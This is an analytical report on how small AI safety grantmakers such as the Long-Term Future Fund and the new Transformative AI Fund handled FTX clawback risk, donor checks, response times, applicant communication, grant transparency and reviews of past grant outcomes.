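The Charity Commission opened a formal inquiry into the British charity on 19 December 2022. Its announcement, *Regulator investigates charity linked to failed cryptocurrency platform*, said there was no sign of wrongdoing by the trustees at that time. The inquiry examined whether the trustees had protected the charity's property and how they had governed the charity, including how they handled conflicts of interest. The Commission published its findings in *Charity Inquiry* on 22 May 2024.

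The Commission found that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" in handling the charity's property. They had set aside the £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money the charity held, and obtained clearance from the National Crime Agency to deal with money that might be the proceeds of crime. They took independent legal advice before settling, and the British charity returned $4,246,503.

The Commission's findings on governance were more critical. One trustee was chief executive of the FTX Foundation and another was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, so it was sometimes unclear whom they were acting for. Trustees didn't have to declare possible conflicts of interest on joining the board until October 2022, a month before the collapse. The charity also had financial policies that it didn't follow or regularly review as its income grew. Both trustees resigned during the inquiry, but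 the Commission found no evidence that a conflict over FTX's money had gone unmanaged.

Effective Ventures (2024) fairly summarised the result as a finding of no wrongdoing, but the inquiry was narrower than that implies. The Commission looked only at the British charity, which had received about 16% of the 2022 money. The Commission's published findings don't cover whether the charity had checked FTX properly before accepting its donations.

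### Checks on donors

Effective Ventures had a policy on checking donors before the collapse, but Robinson isn't sure how much effort anyone put into it. Afterwards, staff had to check the background of everyone who gave, or seemed likely to give, more than $50,000. They used a commercial database of legal cases and reported misconduct, and kept a list of people whose money the charity would refuse. They also gave more weight to a donor's character, even without evidence of a crime. Robinson knows of at least one project that decided not to approach a donor as a result.

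The $50,000 threshold suited an organisation for which such a gift was less than 0.1% of its annual funding. The same gift would be 5% of TAIF's $1 million seed grant. Robinson warns other organisations not to copy the threshold without thinking about their own needs. A small fund might do better to check any donor who supplies more than a certain share of its budget.

Effective Ventures also required each project to keep enough money to operate for some time, and set out when a project could spend a donation and what would happen if the project ran out of money. These rules would have prevented projects from spending money that FTX had promised but not yet paid. A small fund would struggle to keep a separate reserve in case a bankrupt donor's estate demanded money back. Suppose a donor gives $1 million and has a 2% chance of going bankrupt in circumstances that would force the fund to return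 it all. The expected repayment is $20,000, but a reserve of that size would cover very little of a $1 million claim. If the fund kept the whole $1 million in reserve, it couldn't make any grants with it.

Robinson promised in December 2023 to "open source" the improvements where feasible. His later account describes the donor checks and spending rules only in general terms. EA Funds and the other small AI safety funders seem not to have published any rules on which donations they refuse, how they check where money came from or how they would handle a clawback, though some may have internal rules. CEA and the other projects leaving Effective Ventures could take its policies with them, but a donor to TAIF cannot tell which ones still apply.

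### Checks on grantees

There is even less evidence that small funders changed how they check grantees. FTX's failure gave them an obvious reason to ask how much of an applicant's budget came from one donor and what would happen if that donor stopped giving. But the seven things the ARM Fund's managers consider include neither reliance on one donor nor the quality of an organisation's governance. Written grant agreements were already normal, and no published policy shows that funders made them stricter because of FTX.

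The clearest changes were again inside Effective Ventures, which was responsible for its projects as their fiscal sponsor. Its two charities replaced their entire boards and hired chief executives, lawyers and more experienced finance staff. In mid-2022 the British charity had only one in-house lawyer, who had just started and covered every project that operated in the UK. New board members had to declare investments, gifts and close relationships, and the boards now asked about conflicts of interest at every vote. Staff also had to report personal relationships that affected hiring, management or grantmaking. Robinson slightly worries that board members now recuse themselves too often.

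Few small grants justify this much supervision. A researcher on a six-month stipend has no board to inspect, and asking about her reserves would be pointless. But an evaluator could learn a lot about a new organisation with four employees in ten minutes, by asking how many months of salaries it has in the bank and whether it is relying on money that hasn't arrived.

### The break-up of Effective Ventures

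The best-documented change is to legal structure. When several projects belong to one charity, a claim over money that one of them accepted can threaten all the others. The LTFF's donors could have seen the fund threatened in this way even if it had never taken money from FTX. Lawyers also restricted what staff at every project could say about FTX, because one careless statement could have been used against the whole charity. At first, the charities even needed time to work out how much FTX money they held.

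In late 2023 the boards decided to separate all the projects from Effective Ventures over about two years. Most of the projects wanted this anyway. Robinson hoped that separate organisations would no longer share one another's legal, financial and reputational risks, though he admitted that small ones would find it harder to run their own operations.

EA Funds left, but it joined CEA instead of becoming independent. It no longer shares a legal entity with groups such as 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, but it still shares one with CEA's conferences, local groups and online forum. A claim over a donation to TAIF could therefore still cause problems for CEA, as the LTFF's unusual grants did. EA Funds also partly separated from Open Philanthropy in 2023, after the Future Fund closed, but this changed who influenced the funds rather than who was legally responsible for them.

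### Detecting the fraud and limiting the exposure

Small funders can reasonably say they could not have discovered the fraud. Effective Ventures paid the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the crimes. The investigation and related work cost more than $750,000 in legal fees. Robinson thinks that even the new donor checks would probably have missed the fraud, because the database they use mostly lists people whom courts or journalists have already caught. Finding the fraud would have taken at least an expert audit of FTX's finances, which no fund with a few part-time evaluators could do.

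Mintz's finding doesn't settle whether people ignored signs that the donor was reckless or dishonest, because they could have done so without knowing of a crime. Effective Ventures has not published the details outsiders would need to judge this. A fund that can't audit a large corporate donor can still ask whether the donor has a credible independent audit. The commenter who debated Habryka wondered whether the law should strongly protect charities only when such an audit exists.

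A funder could have limited its losses without suspecting anything about FTX. Suppose a fund expects to spend $3 million in a year, half of it from one donor who has paid $750,000 so far. If the donor goes bankrupt after the fund has promised all $3 million to grantees, the fund is $750,000 short, but it can still pay every grant if it has promised only money already in its account. It may still face a clawback claim for the $750,000 it received, which is a good reason to seek legal advice before spending the rest of that money.

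Such caution has drawbacks. An organisation can't easily hire someone using a grant that depends on a donor's next payment, and FTX's money paid for real work before the collapse. A fund could reduce the problem by guaranteeing grantees a smaller amount and telling them clearly which later payments depend on one donor. This would also be sensible for donations from people newly wealthy from AI companies. Many of these donors hold shares in the same company, so a fall in its share price could make several of them cut their giving at once, even if nobody had done anything wrong.

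## Response times and feedback to applicants

When the LTFF began accepting applications all year, EA Funds aimed to evaluate most of them within 21 days and all within 42, and hoped to answer urgent ones within a few days. The fund missed the 21-day and 42-day targets. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* reports a median response time of 29 days from January 2022 to April 2023 and a mean of 54 days over all years.

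### What the published figures count

The EA Infrastructure Fund, which shared staff and systems with the LTFF, had similar results. The table combines the LTFF's figures with those from the EA Infrastructure Fund's *March 2024* (2024) and some that Parikh posted on the EA Forum that month.

| Applications | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| LTFF, January 2022 to April 2023 | 29 days | not given |
| LTFF, all years to mid-2023 | not given | 54 days |
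| EA Infrastructure Fund, all responses | 27 days | 42 days |
| EA Infrastructure Fund, grants it paid | 57 days | 61 days |
| All of EA Funds, applications from the previous 90 days | 20 days | 25 days |

The means are higher than the medians because a few applicants waited a very long time. If 90 of 100 applicants wait 29 days and the other ten wait about nine months, the median is 29 days and the mean is 54. Bergal calls the LTFF's mean "very unstable", since a few very old cases can change it a lot.

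The median may also understate the wait for a full evaluation if it includes desk rejections, which take little time. The LTFF desk-rejected about a quarter of its applications in this period. If it sent all of those rejections within 29 days, only about a third of the applicants who got a full evaluation heard back that quickly. The EA Infrastructure Fund's figures also suggest that successful applicants wait longer, although its 57 days may include legal checks and payment.

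Parikh's figures look better partly because of the applications he chose. He counted those that had arrived in the last 30, 60 or 90 days, including some that were still open. For the last 30 days he reported a mean of 14 days and a median of 15. If he counted each open application's wait so far, a fund that received applications at a steady rate and answered none would have reported a mean and median of 15 days. The 90-day figures are more informative, but they still leave out everyone who had been waiting more than 90 days. If the funds closed a constant share of their open applications each day, a reported mean of 25 days would correspond to a true mean of about 43.

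Parikh recalled that counting applications decided in the last 30 days had given similar results. That would answer much of this objection, but he wasn't certain and meant to check again.

### Why the longest waits do the most harm

Our researcher can plan for a six-week wait. If she has savings for three months, the second month of waiting does her little harm, but in the fourth she may have to take a job and drop the project. An approval in the fifth month would come too late. Parikh thought that a few very late decisions made applying much worse overall. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* similarly says that people who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a safer job with less impact.

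Slow decisions can also make grants more expensive. One EA Forum commenter advised people who live on grants to budget for up to six months of unpaid time around each one. If our researcher added just two months at her current rate, she would ask for about $66,700 instead of $50,000 for the same work.

### How a queue builds up

A rule from the mathematics of queues, called Little's law, relates waiting times to the number of open cases:

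open cases = applications arriving per day × average wait in days

The LTFF received 878 applications in the year to March 2023, or about 2.4 a day. With a mean wait of 54 days, it would have had about 130 applications open at any time. This estimate is only illustrative, because the 54-day mean covers the fund's whole history and the 878 applications cover one year.

The same rule can be used to estimate the mean wait from a backlog. In March 2024 Parikh wrote that the LTFF had more than 100 applications open. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report 825 applications over the previous eleven months, or about 2.5 a day. If that backlog was typical, the mean wait was at least 40 days. This is a reason to doubt that the 25-day figure, which covered all of EA Funds, described the wait for LTFF applicants.

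If the managers decided only 90% of the applications that arrived, the backlog would grow by 88 a year, and a new applicant would wait about 40 days longer than someone who applied a year earlier. If the managers then began deciding applications as fast as they arrived, the backlog would stop growing but wouldn't shrink. Reducing it from 130 to 50 would bring the mean wait down to about three weeks. At three hours per application, deciding the extra 80 would take 240 hours, or six weeks of full-time work, and the fund would need to do this only once if it then kept pace with new applications.

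Spending more time reading applications wouldn't resolve every delay. Parikh said most of the long delays had unrelated causes, such as a complicated legal question or a bug in the application-tracking software. A commenter suggested reviewing all applications older than about twice the median response time every two weeks and checking that each applicant had up-to-date information. Parikh replied that EA Funds already did some of this, but applicants' accounts show it still missed cases.

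Bergal was pushing the LTFF to prioritise applications that looked especially promising at a quick glance. If these take as long to assess as the others, moving them forward leaves the mean wait unchanged but makes everyone else wait longer, including in the slowest cases. That may still be worthwhile for the fund.

### Fixed rounds and rolling applications

With three evenly spaced rounds a year, someone who has an idea at a random time waits two months on average for the next deadline, and up to four. If evaluation takes another month, the total wait is one to five months, with an average of three. A project that needs an answer in three weeks couldn't use these rounds, because even someone who applies at the deadline would wait a month. The LTFF's rolling system was faster on average, with a mean of 54 days.

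Applicants to a fixed round know when they will hear back, whereas a rolling fund can leave an application open indefinitely. Fixed rounds also suited the LTFF's part-time managers better.

*Lightcone Commons* accepts applications at any time, but the platform makes most of its decisions in rounds three months apart. Recommendations were due around 23 October 2026 for applications received by 23 August, and around 23 January 2027 for later ones, so someone who applied on 24 August would wait about five months. A commenter complained that waits of two to five months were longer than those at other major grantmakers.

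Habryka replied that after the first round, waits would average about two months, and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds, perhaps in early 2027, with decisions in two to three weeks. To achieve either, he would have to shorten the two-month gap between the deadline and the recommendations, since even someone who applies on the deadline waits that long. Direct grantors are supposed to handle urgent cases. In later rounds, Habryka aims for most successful applicants to get at least part of their money from a direct grantor within one or two weeks of applying.

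The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) tells applicants within two weeks of the deadline whether they have won a speculation grant, a quick grant that guarantees them consideration in the main round. This gives them an early indication of their chances, since over 95% of the applications SFF evaluated in past rounds had one. Applicants without one can start looking for funding elsewhere, while the rest wait longer for a decision. For 2026, SFF planned to announce its recommendations throughout the autumn.

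Lightspeed Grants had a fixed deadline, aimed to decide within 60 days, and designed a form that applicants could complete in one or two hours, according to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*. Habryka later said the round had paid $20,000 honorariums to five evaluators and used about eight months of staff time.

Funders outside AI safety can be much slower. Friends Provident Foundation's *Application timeframes* says a decision usually takes six to eight months from the first enquiry. A charity with reserves can wait that long more easily than a researcher who needs the grant to pay rent.

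### Applicants left without news

In the summer of 2023, the LTFF put its weakest fundable grants on hold. A commenter on its grant report had just spoken to an applicant who didn't know about the hold, and asked whether the fund had told applicants. Another person replied that they had applied in late April and emailed twice over four months without an answer. The fund apologised and said it had just sent that applicant an explanation.

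A hold can be worse for an applicant than a rejection, because someone who still hopes for the money may turn down other work. The fund couldn't know how much it would raise, but it could have sent everyone affected a standard email saying that they had passed the bar and that it didn't yet have the money.

The most detailed complaint came from a psychotherapist who wanted to treat people in effective altruism for free. He applied to the EA Infrastructure Fund on 20 October 2023 and gave 24 November as a hard deadline. He says the automatic reply told him to expect a decision by then, so he stopped taking new clients in advance.

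No decision had come by 5 December, when Parikh apologised and assured the therapist of an update "within the next few days". On 18 December Parikh wrote that the fund expected to decide that week. On 30 January he said the fund was interested in a grant on different terms, subject to legal review. The therapist took this as an approval and made promises to other people. By March he had sent 35 emails to three managers without getting a final answer, and he published an account accusing the fund of lying to him.

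Parikh apologised for the poor communication and took responsibility for many of the errors. He said the fund had rejected the original proposal in January because he didn't believe it could show the public benefit that charity law requires. The fund was still looking for a lawful way to make the revised grant, he said. He had not known that the therapist had stopped taking clients. He said he had generally given aims, not firm commitments, but should have made the difference clearer.

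The 18 December email supports him, since it gave only an expectation, but the 5 December email reads as a promise. The record shows missed dates and unclear messages, not an intention to deceive. Some commenters thought the therapist should have waited for a signed agreement before changing his plans. That is good advice, but a first-time applicant may not know it, and the fund could have told the therapist in January that he didn't yet have a grant.

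The manager first assigned to the case said he had begun too late to meet the deadline. The fund had shrunk from five part-time managers to himself and Parikh, and he doubted that the two of them together had given it more than a quarter of one full-time job over the previous three months. EA Funds had warned on its application form that it was too busy to meet its usual aims, but elsewhere on its website it still said that decisions usually took 21 days.

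Several other applicants to the two funds then described long delays and unanswered emails, including one who had waited four months for the LTFF. Another had found the process stressful but blamed overwork and legal trouble rather than unprofessional staff. Parikh pointed to the funds' anonymous feedback form, where applicants rated communication with evaluators at 4.7 out of 5 and processing time at 4.58. He didn't know what share of applicants filled it in. The high scores and the complaints could both be accurate if most applicants had a good experience and a few had a very bad one.

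### Reasons for a rejection

Rejected applicants often want to know why. A researcher who learns that her method fails on larger models can change it or stop, but if she learns that the fund ran out of money, she can apply elsewhere with the same plan. Without a reason, she may spend months on the wrong response or send the same fund another application that it will also reject. One repeat applicant to the EA Infrastructure Fund asked for a single line of feedback because he thought it would save both sides time.

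When funders give reasons, applicants can also correct mistakes. That applicant eventually got written feedback, and says it wrongly claimed that his organisation's accounts were closed when he had linked to them in the application. Another applicant recalled that, on a call, the evaluator raised problems the application had already covered and then could not defend the rejection. Both stories come only from the applicants, and the second was told several years after the events. If they are accurate, the feedback exposed weak decisions that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

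The main argument against giving rejected applicants reasons is that it takes time. The LTFF turned down about 666 applications in the eleven months to March 2024. Fifteen minutes of feedback for each would have taken about 167 hours, enough to evaluate some 55 more applications. Applicants who disagree will also write back, and answering their objections may prompt more.

Feedback can also teach applicants to write what the fund wants to read. If a fund asks for a clearer account of how a project reduces AI risk, it may get a better description of unchanged work, and its evaluators will find it harder to tell good plans from bad ones. This is less of a problem when applicants can't easily fake following the advice. For example, an applicant who is asked to test the method on a larger model has to run the experiment.

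Funders have tried quicker forms of feedback. ACX Grants (2025), Scott Alexander's programme, funded 42 of 654 applications and addressed the other 612 in one public note. The note gave several reasons for rejection: some ideas were good but too hard to evaluate in enough depth, others involved conflicts of interest or didn't fit the programme, and money was short. This took almost no time, but applicants couldn't tell which reason applied to them. SFF asks its recommenders to give some positive or negative feedback to the organisations they evaluate, according to a comment on *Lightcone Commons*.

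A small fund could have its evaluator choose one reason for each rejection from a short list, such as out of scope, too little money, unable to assess, or doubts about the plan. At a minute each, 666 rejections would take about eleven hours. The fund could save longer explanations for applicants just below the bar, who are the most likely to succeed with a revised application.

### Publishing response times instead of promising them

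TAIF has declined to promise a response time until it is confident it can meet one. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, Lundin calls quick and reliable answers one of the fund's top priorities but warns that answers will take longer in the first few months. He asks people to judge the fund by its quarterly reports, which are to include measured response times, rather than by its launch post.

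This is better than repeating the 21-day target, because applicants who plan around the target are misled when the fund misses it. But applicants would learn little from a single average. A commenter on the psychotherapist's complaint proposed a more useful set of figures. The fund would count only applications at least three months old, report what share still had no answer, and show how long it took for 20%, 50%, 80% and 95% of applicants to hear back. It would also say whether the figures included quick rejections. Parikh thought the approach reasonable but noted that such figures could take a lot of resources to maintain.

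TAIF will also need to give dates to individual applicants, especially those whose cases go to a lawyer. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the managers made a similar commitment to people with open LTFF applications, promising each of them an answer either way and saying they would tell applicants directly if they passed an application to TAIF.

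## Public write-ups and anonymous grants

Applicants to the LTFF get an answer, but donors, other funders and people thinking of applying see only what the fund publishes. How much it publishes has changed more than once. In 2019 it explained every grant, sometimes at great length. By 2022 it had stopped writing regular reports and was letting recipients stay off the public list. In 2023 it started explaining grants again, but only a few of them.

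### The long write-ups of April 2019

In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) posted recommendations for 23 grants, worth $923,150, on the EA Forum. The manager most excited about a grant usually wrote the explanation, and its length depended on who had time. The managers explained Shahar Avin's $40,000 grant for AI strategy research in two sentences, mostly saying that they liked his past work and that people they trusted had recommended him. Habryka, one of the managers, wrote up 14 grants in far more detail. He thought funders told people too little about their decisions, and he tried to give his real reasons even when another argument would have been easier to defend in public.

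The post drew more than 180 comments. One reader found four grants in them, worth $138,000 together, that several people had questioned. One was $28,000 to give maths olympiad contestants a Harry Potter fan novel that teaches scientific reasoning. Two, worth $40,000 in total, went to people without a specific project. The last was $70,000 for Metaculus, a forecasting website that some thought should have offered shares in return.

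The discussion also revealed facts that the write-ups had left out. Habryka explained that the managers had turned down some promising plans from strangers because they had no time to assess the applicants. He also estimated that each grant cost CEA about $2,000 to process, which was why the fund wouldn't make grants under $10,000. Commenters objected to both policies. Two years later the fund was considering requests for as little as $1,000, though the change may have had causes other than these objections.

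Sharing an assessment can also help a grantmaker find mistakes in it. Habryka sent his doubts about the EA Hotel, a nearly free residence in Blackpool for people working on effective altruist projects, to its founder, and later posted them with the founder's permission. Habryka thought the hotel had been too eager for press coverage. The founder replied that journalists had turned up uninvited and that he had since refused about 20 requests, and Habryka decided that he had been mostly wrong about this.

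Several readers praised the post, and one found it more informative than a typical report from GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for its openness. The same reader warned that if Habryka had to defend 14 write-ups against uncharitable and sometimes rude comments, managers would write fewer of them. Another expected recipients to refuse consent if strangers might ridicule them. A third disagreed, arguing that grantmakers need criticism to improve and should welcome it even when it is hostile.

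That is reasonable advice for managers, who chose a public role and could respond to criticism, but recipients had less to gain. One write-up quoted an applicant's description of their burnout and disability, and strangers then debated whether the fund should have paid for that person's recovery. Habryka said he was quite happy with how people had received the post.

The fund also published its forum post before CEA had finished its legal checks, so the post included two grants, worth $48,000 together, that the fund never paid. The official record, the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), lists only the other 21, worth $875,150. CEA turned down one of the two, partly on legal grounds, and hadn't yet decided on the grant for the novels when a private donor paid for them. A private donor eventually funded the rejected grant too.

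### What a useful write-up contains

Habryka's write-up of the Metaculus grant is fairly short but gives a donor most of the information they need. He thought the site, which had about 10,000 registered users, provided a valuable service and cooperated well with other organisations. But nobody ran it full-time, it had far fewer resources than a similar forecasting project, and he didn't know the applicant well. The fund therefore gave $70,000 of the $150,000 requested. Habryka hoped the money would help Metaculus hire a full-time leader, a result anyone could check a year later, and he could imagine recommending the whole amount if it found the right person.

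That write-up mentions no disagreement among the managers, whereas the account of Alignment Ecosystem Development describes the two managers who doubted the grant and the one who pushed for it. Zhang and colleagues add that Habryka wasn't particularly enthusiastic about any single project the group ran, but had heard of many people it had helped. This shows donors that his support depended more on testimony than on the quality of the websites. But the account gives no test of success. The grant included $66,000 for staff, and the managers could easily have said what they expected the staff to finish.

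Donors also need to know how well the evaluator understood the work and how much they relied on other people's opinions. When Habryka recommended $30,000 for Alexander Turner in 2019, he wrote that he would not have supported a grant of that size without endorsements from researchers he trusted, because he expected little from the research direction himself. In 2023 he wrote about a $100,000 grant for Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of safe learning machines. He said he had engaged relatively little with her central research and had judged it mainly through references and her contributions to other discussions.

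Writing the reasons down early also helps. In the 2023 report by Bergal and colleagues, Zhang printed his March 2022 notes on a $200,000 grant to the founders of Manifold, a prediction market company, followed by his second thoughts from June 2023. The notes show that he was betting on three good engineers, not on prediction markets. If he had written them only after the company became popular, readers would have had to trust his memory. A fund can also offer recipients the chance to disagree with its write-up, which takes one email. In his write-up of a $71,000 grant to explore changes to US rules on prediction markets, Zhang included two points on which the recipient disagreed with him.

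Write-ups also help applicants. In the same report, Habryka explained that he set stipends at about 30% below industry pay and thought self-employed people should get 20% to 40% more to cover costs such as health insurance. Our researcher could use those figures to decide whether $50,000 is a sensible request.

### Fewer explanations, more grants

Bergal stopped requiring detailed reports after the one covering grants through 2021, because the managers were overwhelmed with applications. The fund relied instead on a public database, where a typical entry lists little more than the recipient, the amount and a line about the purpose. She hoped managers would still publish explanations on their own, but they mostly didn't, and she later thought it obvious that they wouldn't without her active encouragement.

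The figures support her argument. If a write-up takes two hours, writing up the 23 grants of April 2019 took 46 hours. Writing up the 263 grants made in the year to March 2023 would have taken 526 hours, or about a fifth of the managers' total time. They could have evaluated roughly 175 applications in those hours.

She also ended mandatory public reporting, so a recipient could ask the fund to leave a grant out of the database. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, she describes both changes as a choice between adding to what the community knows and making more good grants. She had always believed more in making good grants as a way for the fund to do good. She still thought both changes were right, though she regretted the shortage of reports and accepted that others might disagree.

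Dropping the write-ups saved hundreds of hours, but letting recipients stay private saved almost no time, because adding a recipient to a database takes a few minutes. The option of privacy attracted applicants who would otherwise have stayed away, and Bergal believes it brought in better grants. A fund could therefore stop writing long reports and still list every recipient, or keep writing them and let some recipients stay private.

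The fund resumed publishing selective reports in August 2023, when it was trying to depend less on Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 45% of its money in 2022. Bergal expected the fund to publish more of them as it did more of its own fundraising. The next report, in 2024, explained six of 141 grants. Zhang wrote all six explanations and warned that the grants were probably unrepresentative of the average grant and certainly of the marginal one. The fund illustrated marginal grants with fictional examples instead.

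### How much the LTFF kept private

The LTFF had two kinds of private grant. For an anonymised grant, it published the amount and purpose but withheld the recipient's name. An unreported grant had no public entry.

| Period | Anonymised | Unreported |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 to April 2023 | no separate figure | 52 grantees, $1.41M, about 11% of the money recommended |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 25 grantees, $790,251, about 13% | 13 grantees, $529,819, about 8% |

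The unreported share fell from about 11% of the money to 8%, and from about 16% of grantees to 9%. Adding anonymised grants to unreported ones gives 21% for the later period, which could be misread as a near doubling of secrecy. Some recipients may have accepted anonymity instead of asking for no report, but this can't be confirmed because the earlier report doesn't count anonymised grants.

The private grants were not unusually large on average. In the first period, unreported grantees received an average of about $27,000, compared with about $37,000 across the whole fund. In the second, unreported grantees averaged about $41,000 and anonymised grantees about $32,000, compared with $38,000 overall. The private grants could still include one or two very large ones, which the fund could have ruled out by publishing the size of the largest.

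### Reasons for privacy and against it

Zhang says private grants originally had two purposes. The more common one was to protect people with sensitive personal concerns, which could include the risk of punishment by a government hostile to foreign funders. Less often, privacy let people work on information that others could misuse, as with the anonymous $17,000 grant for research on weaknesses in new biotechnology. An attacker who learned that researcher's name might have known whose computer to break into.

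A public link to the funder can also hinder the work. Zhang thought in 2023 that ties to effective altruism had become a moderate liability for someone trying to influence US regulators, although the grant recipient still considered them an advantage. If Zhang was right, some policy researchers would have turned down grants that had to be listed publicly.

Donors can't check an anonymous grant, and anonymity can also hide a conflict of interest. If a fund manager's former housemate receives an anonymous grant, readers can't notice the connection, even if the fund has a rule that it must publish such ties. Other funders also lose information. Manifund maintains *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants compiled from public sources, which can't include a grant that nobody has made public. Anyone who uses such a database to find neglected work will underestimate how much money sensitive subjects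 get.

By 2024 Zhang had turned slightly against anonymous grants. He suspected that some recipients asked for anonymity only because having a public funder can be annoying. He thought this was understandable in each case but bad for the community, because it made it harder to see who was funding what. Another fund manager who read a draft disagreed with this change of mind, but Zhang doesn't give the colleague's reasons. One plausible objection is that a fund that questions every request will drive away people with serious reasons for anonymity, who may not be able to explain them safely to a stranger.

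Neither gave a count. The fund could have got one by asking each recipient to choose a reason from a short list, such as personal safety, hazardous information, an employer's rules or preference. If half chose preference, Zhang's worry would be justified. The fund might then refuse those requests, or withhold the recipients' names but still publish something about their grants.

### Manifund, Longview and TAIF

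Manifund publishes a list of its regrants with each regrantor's name and reasoning. By mid-2026 it covered 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million. Nobody has to compile a report months later, so the explanations are less likely to be left out when staff are busy. But the explanation comes from the person who wanted to make the grant, and because there is no vote, there is no dissent to record. A researcher who needs secrecy would have to find another funder.

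By contrast, Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, sends reports on its private funds only to donors, and says this lets it support riskier or confidential projects. According to Longview's *Frontier AI Fund*, the fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months and offers its report to people who might give more than $100,000. Those donors may learn more than any public report could tell them. But critics and small donors can't see the report, and a critic is more likely than a satisfied donor to spot a bad grant. This model would suit TAIF badly because TAIF seeks donations of every size.

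TAIF promises to be "transparent by default". It will keep using EA Funds' database and plans to publish quarterly reports that break down grants by subject and size, assess their impact, and explain representative grants. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says that a grant will be left out of the database, but still counted in the totals, if the fund and the recipient agree that the work should not be public. In its published figures, the LTFF describes privacy as something grantees requested. If TAIF's staff actually assess whether privacy is needed, they can turn down requests made for convenience.

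TAIF had apparently not published its first report by 4 December 2026. The report was not due for almost four more weeks, so nobody can yet tell how well the plan works.

Detailed totals could also reveal private grants. If a quarterly report shows $210,000 for AI governance, and the public governance grants in the database add up to $170,000, readers can work out that the fund privately gave $40,000 to governance work. In a small field, they may guess who received it. The LTFF had only 13 unreported grantees in eleven months, or three or four a quarter, and TAIF starts with much less money. It would be safer to publish the private totals once a year, without dividing them by subject.

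### What a busy fund could keep up

The LTFF's long write-ups stopped because they required hours that nobody had. A minimum standard should therefore take little time and not depend on one enthusiastic author. For a fund that makes 250 grants a year, the work might look like this:

| Disclosure | Time per year |
|---|---|
| One line for every grant paid, with the recipient, amount, purpose, recommending manager and any recusal | 21 hours, at five minutes each |
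| Short explanations of 20 grants chosen at random | 20 hours, at one hour each |
| Number, total and largest size of private grants, with the reasons for privacy | about 8 hours |

That comes to 49 hours, or less than 2% of the time the LTFF's managers had in 2023. For an anonymised grant, the fund would leave out the names and describe the purpose more vaguely, but could still say whether anyone had recused themselves. Random selection matters because managers who choose their own examples will tend to pick interesting or successful ones. If the fund draws a private grant, it can draw again and say that it did.

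The explanations can be very short if the principal investigator drafts them at the time of the decision. For our researcher, one might read: "We gave $50,000 for six months' work on detecting deception in language models. Her earlier experiments were careful, and few people are testing this method. The method may fail on larger models, and one manager thought a company would fund the work anyway. We will consider the grant a success if she publishes a clear result on a large model, even a negative one." The researcher should see the text before the fund publishes it.

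Someone outside the fund should also read the files on private grants once a year, since the public can't. Giving What We Can might do this when it evaluates TAIF in early 2027, but a fund can't count on an evaluator being free. Of the eight funds and other evaluators that Giving What We Can approached in 2026, only one was available and ready for an evaluation. A manager from another fund could read a dozen private files in an afternoon, if the recipients had agreed to this in their grant agreements.

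## Published reviews of what past grants achieved

EA Funds' public database lists the recipient and purpose of most of the 820 or more grants that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made, but not what the recipients did with them. To find out, someone has to ask the grantee, wait for the grantee to apply again, or search for the finished work.

### How funders learn about results

LTFF grantees sent in a progress report every six months. Someone at EA Funds described the system in the discussion of Nicolae's *Review of Past Grants* (2024), a critical post on the EA Forum, and said the reports helped the fund evaluate later applications from the same person. The fund was also trying out office hours where grantees could talk about their progress. It had paid some grantees in stages, but agreeing on the conditions for each payment in advance could easily double the time it took to evaluate an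 application.

Progress reports usually come too early to show much. If our researcher writes hers in the week her $50,000 runs out, she can report that her method worked on a small model and failed on a larger one, but she can't yet know whether anyone will use the result. She may also hope the reader will give her another grant. Robert Long called his $7,200 grant "absolutely clutch" in his final report to Manifund, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever*. The best evidence that the grant mattered so much is Eleos AI, which he founded a year after the grant.

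Evaluators have a practical reason to check what a grant produced when the grantee applies for renewal. Longview Philanthropy forecasts what some of its grants will achieve, but as of 2023 it checked those forecasts only when renewing a grant, according to *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023). A fund that checks results only at renewal won't hear from grantees who gave up. It will also lose track of some of its best grantees, such as Joseph Bloom, who now works for the UK government and doesn't need another small grant.

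Anyone, including people the fund would never have chosen as reviewers, can search for a grantee's work online. But a search won't find private grants or unpublished work.

### Sempere's review of the 2018 and 2019 grants

The only published count of successes and failures among the LTFF's grants seems to be from 2021. Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* reviewed the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, after recipients had had at least two years to produce something. He searched briefly for each recipient on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum. He consulted few other people, partly to keep the cost down and partly to see how much an outsider could learn alone.

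He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. He also declined to judge grants where he knew something that people had told him before a review was in prospect. That left 23 grants worth $803,650:

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 (26%) | $178,500 (22%) |
| Met expectations | 5 (22%) | $147,250 (18%) |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 (13%) | $80,000 (10%) |
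| Failed | 3 (13%) | $110,000 (13%) |
| Unknown, for lack of information | 6 (26%) | $287,900 (36%) |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations, and they account for just over 40% of the money. If all six grants with unknown outcomes also succeeded, the figure would be 17 of 23 (74%). Those six averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the others, so the missing outcomes cover a larger share of the money than of the grants.

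Sempere's text gives a success rate of "30 to 40%", which doesn't match his table. He doesn't explain the range, but he may have kept the five excluded grants in the total, since eleven of 28 grants is 39%, and those eleven received 33% of the money. If so, he counted as failures five grants that he never judged, and 48% is the better minimum for the grants he reviewed.

He judged each grant by whether it had achieved what the fund's explanation proposed, or something of similar value if the plan had changed. This is a sensible way to compare a workshop with a year of mathematics, but it doesn't show how large each success was. A cheap workshop that went better than planned and a project that started a new research field could both count as beating expectations.

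For the same reason, the success rate doesn't show whether the fund took enough risk. Sempere found the rate disappointing at first, then thought it might be about right for hits-based giving. Someone else could conclude that the fund was too cautious, since about half of its supposedly speculative grants achieved what the grantees had promised. To choose between these readings, a reviewer would have to estimate how much good the best few grants did.

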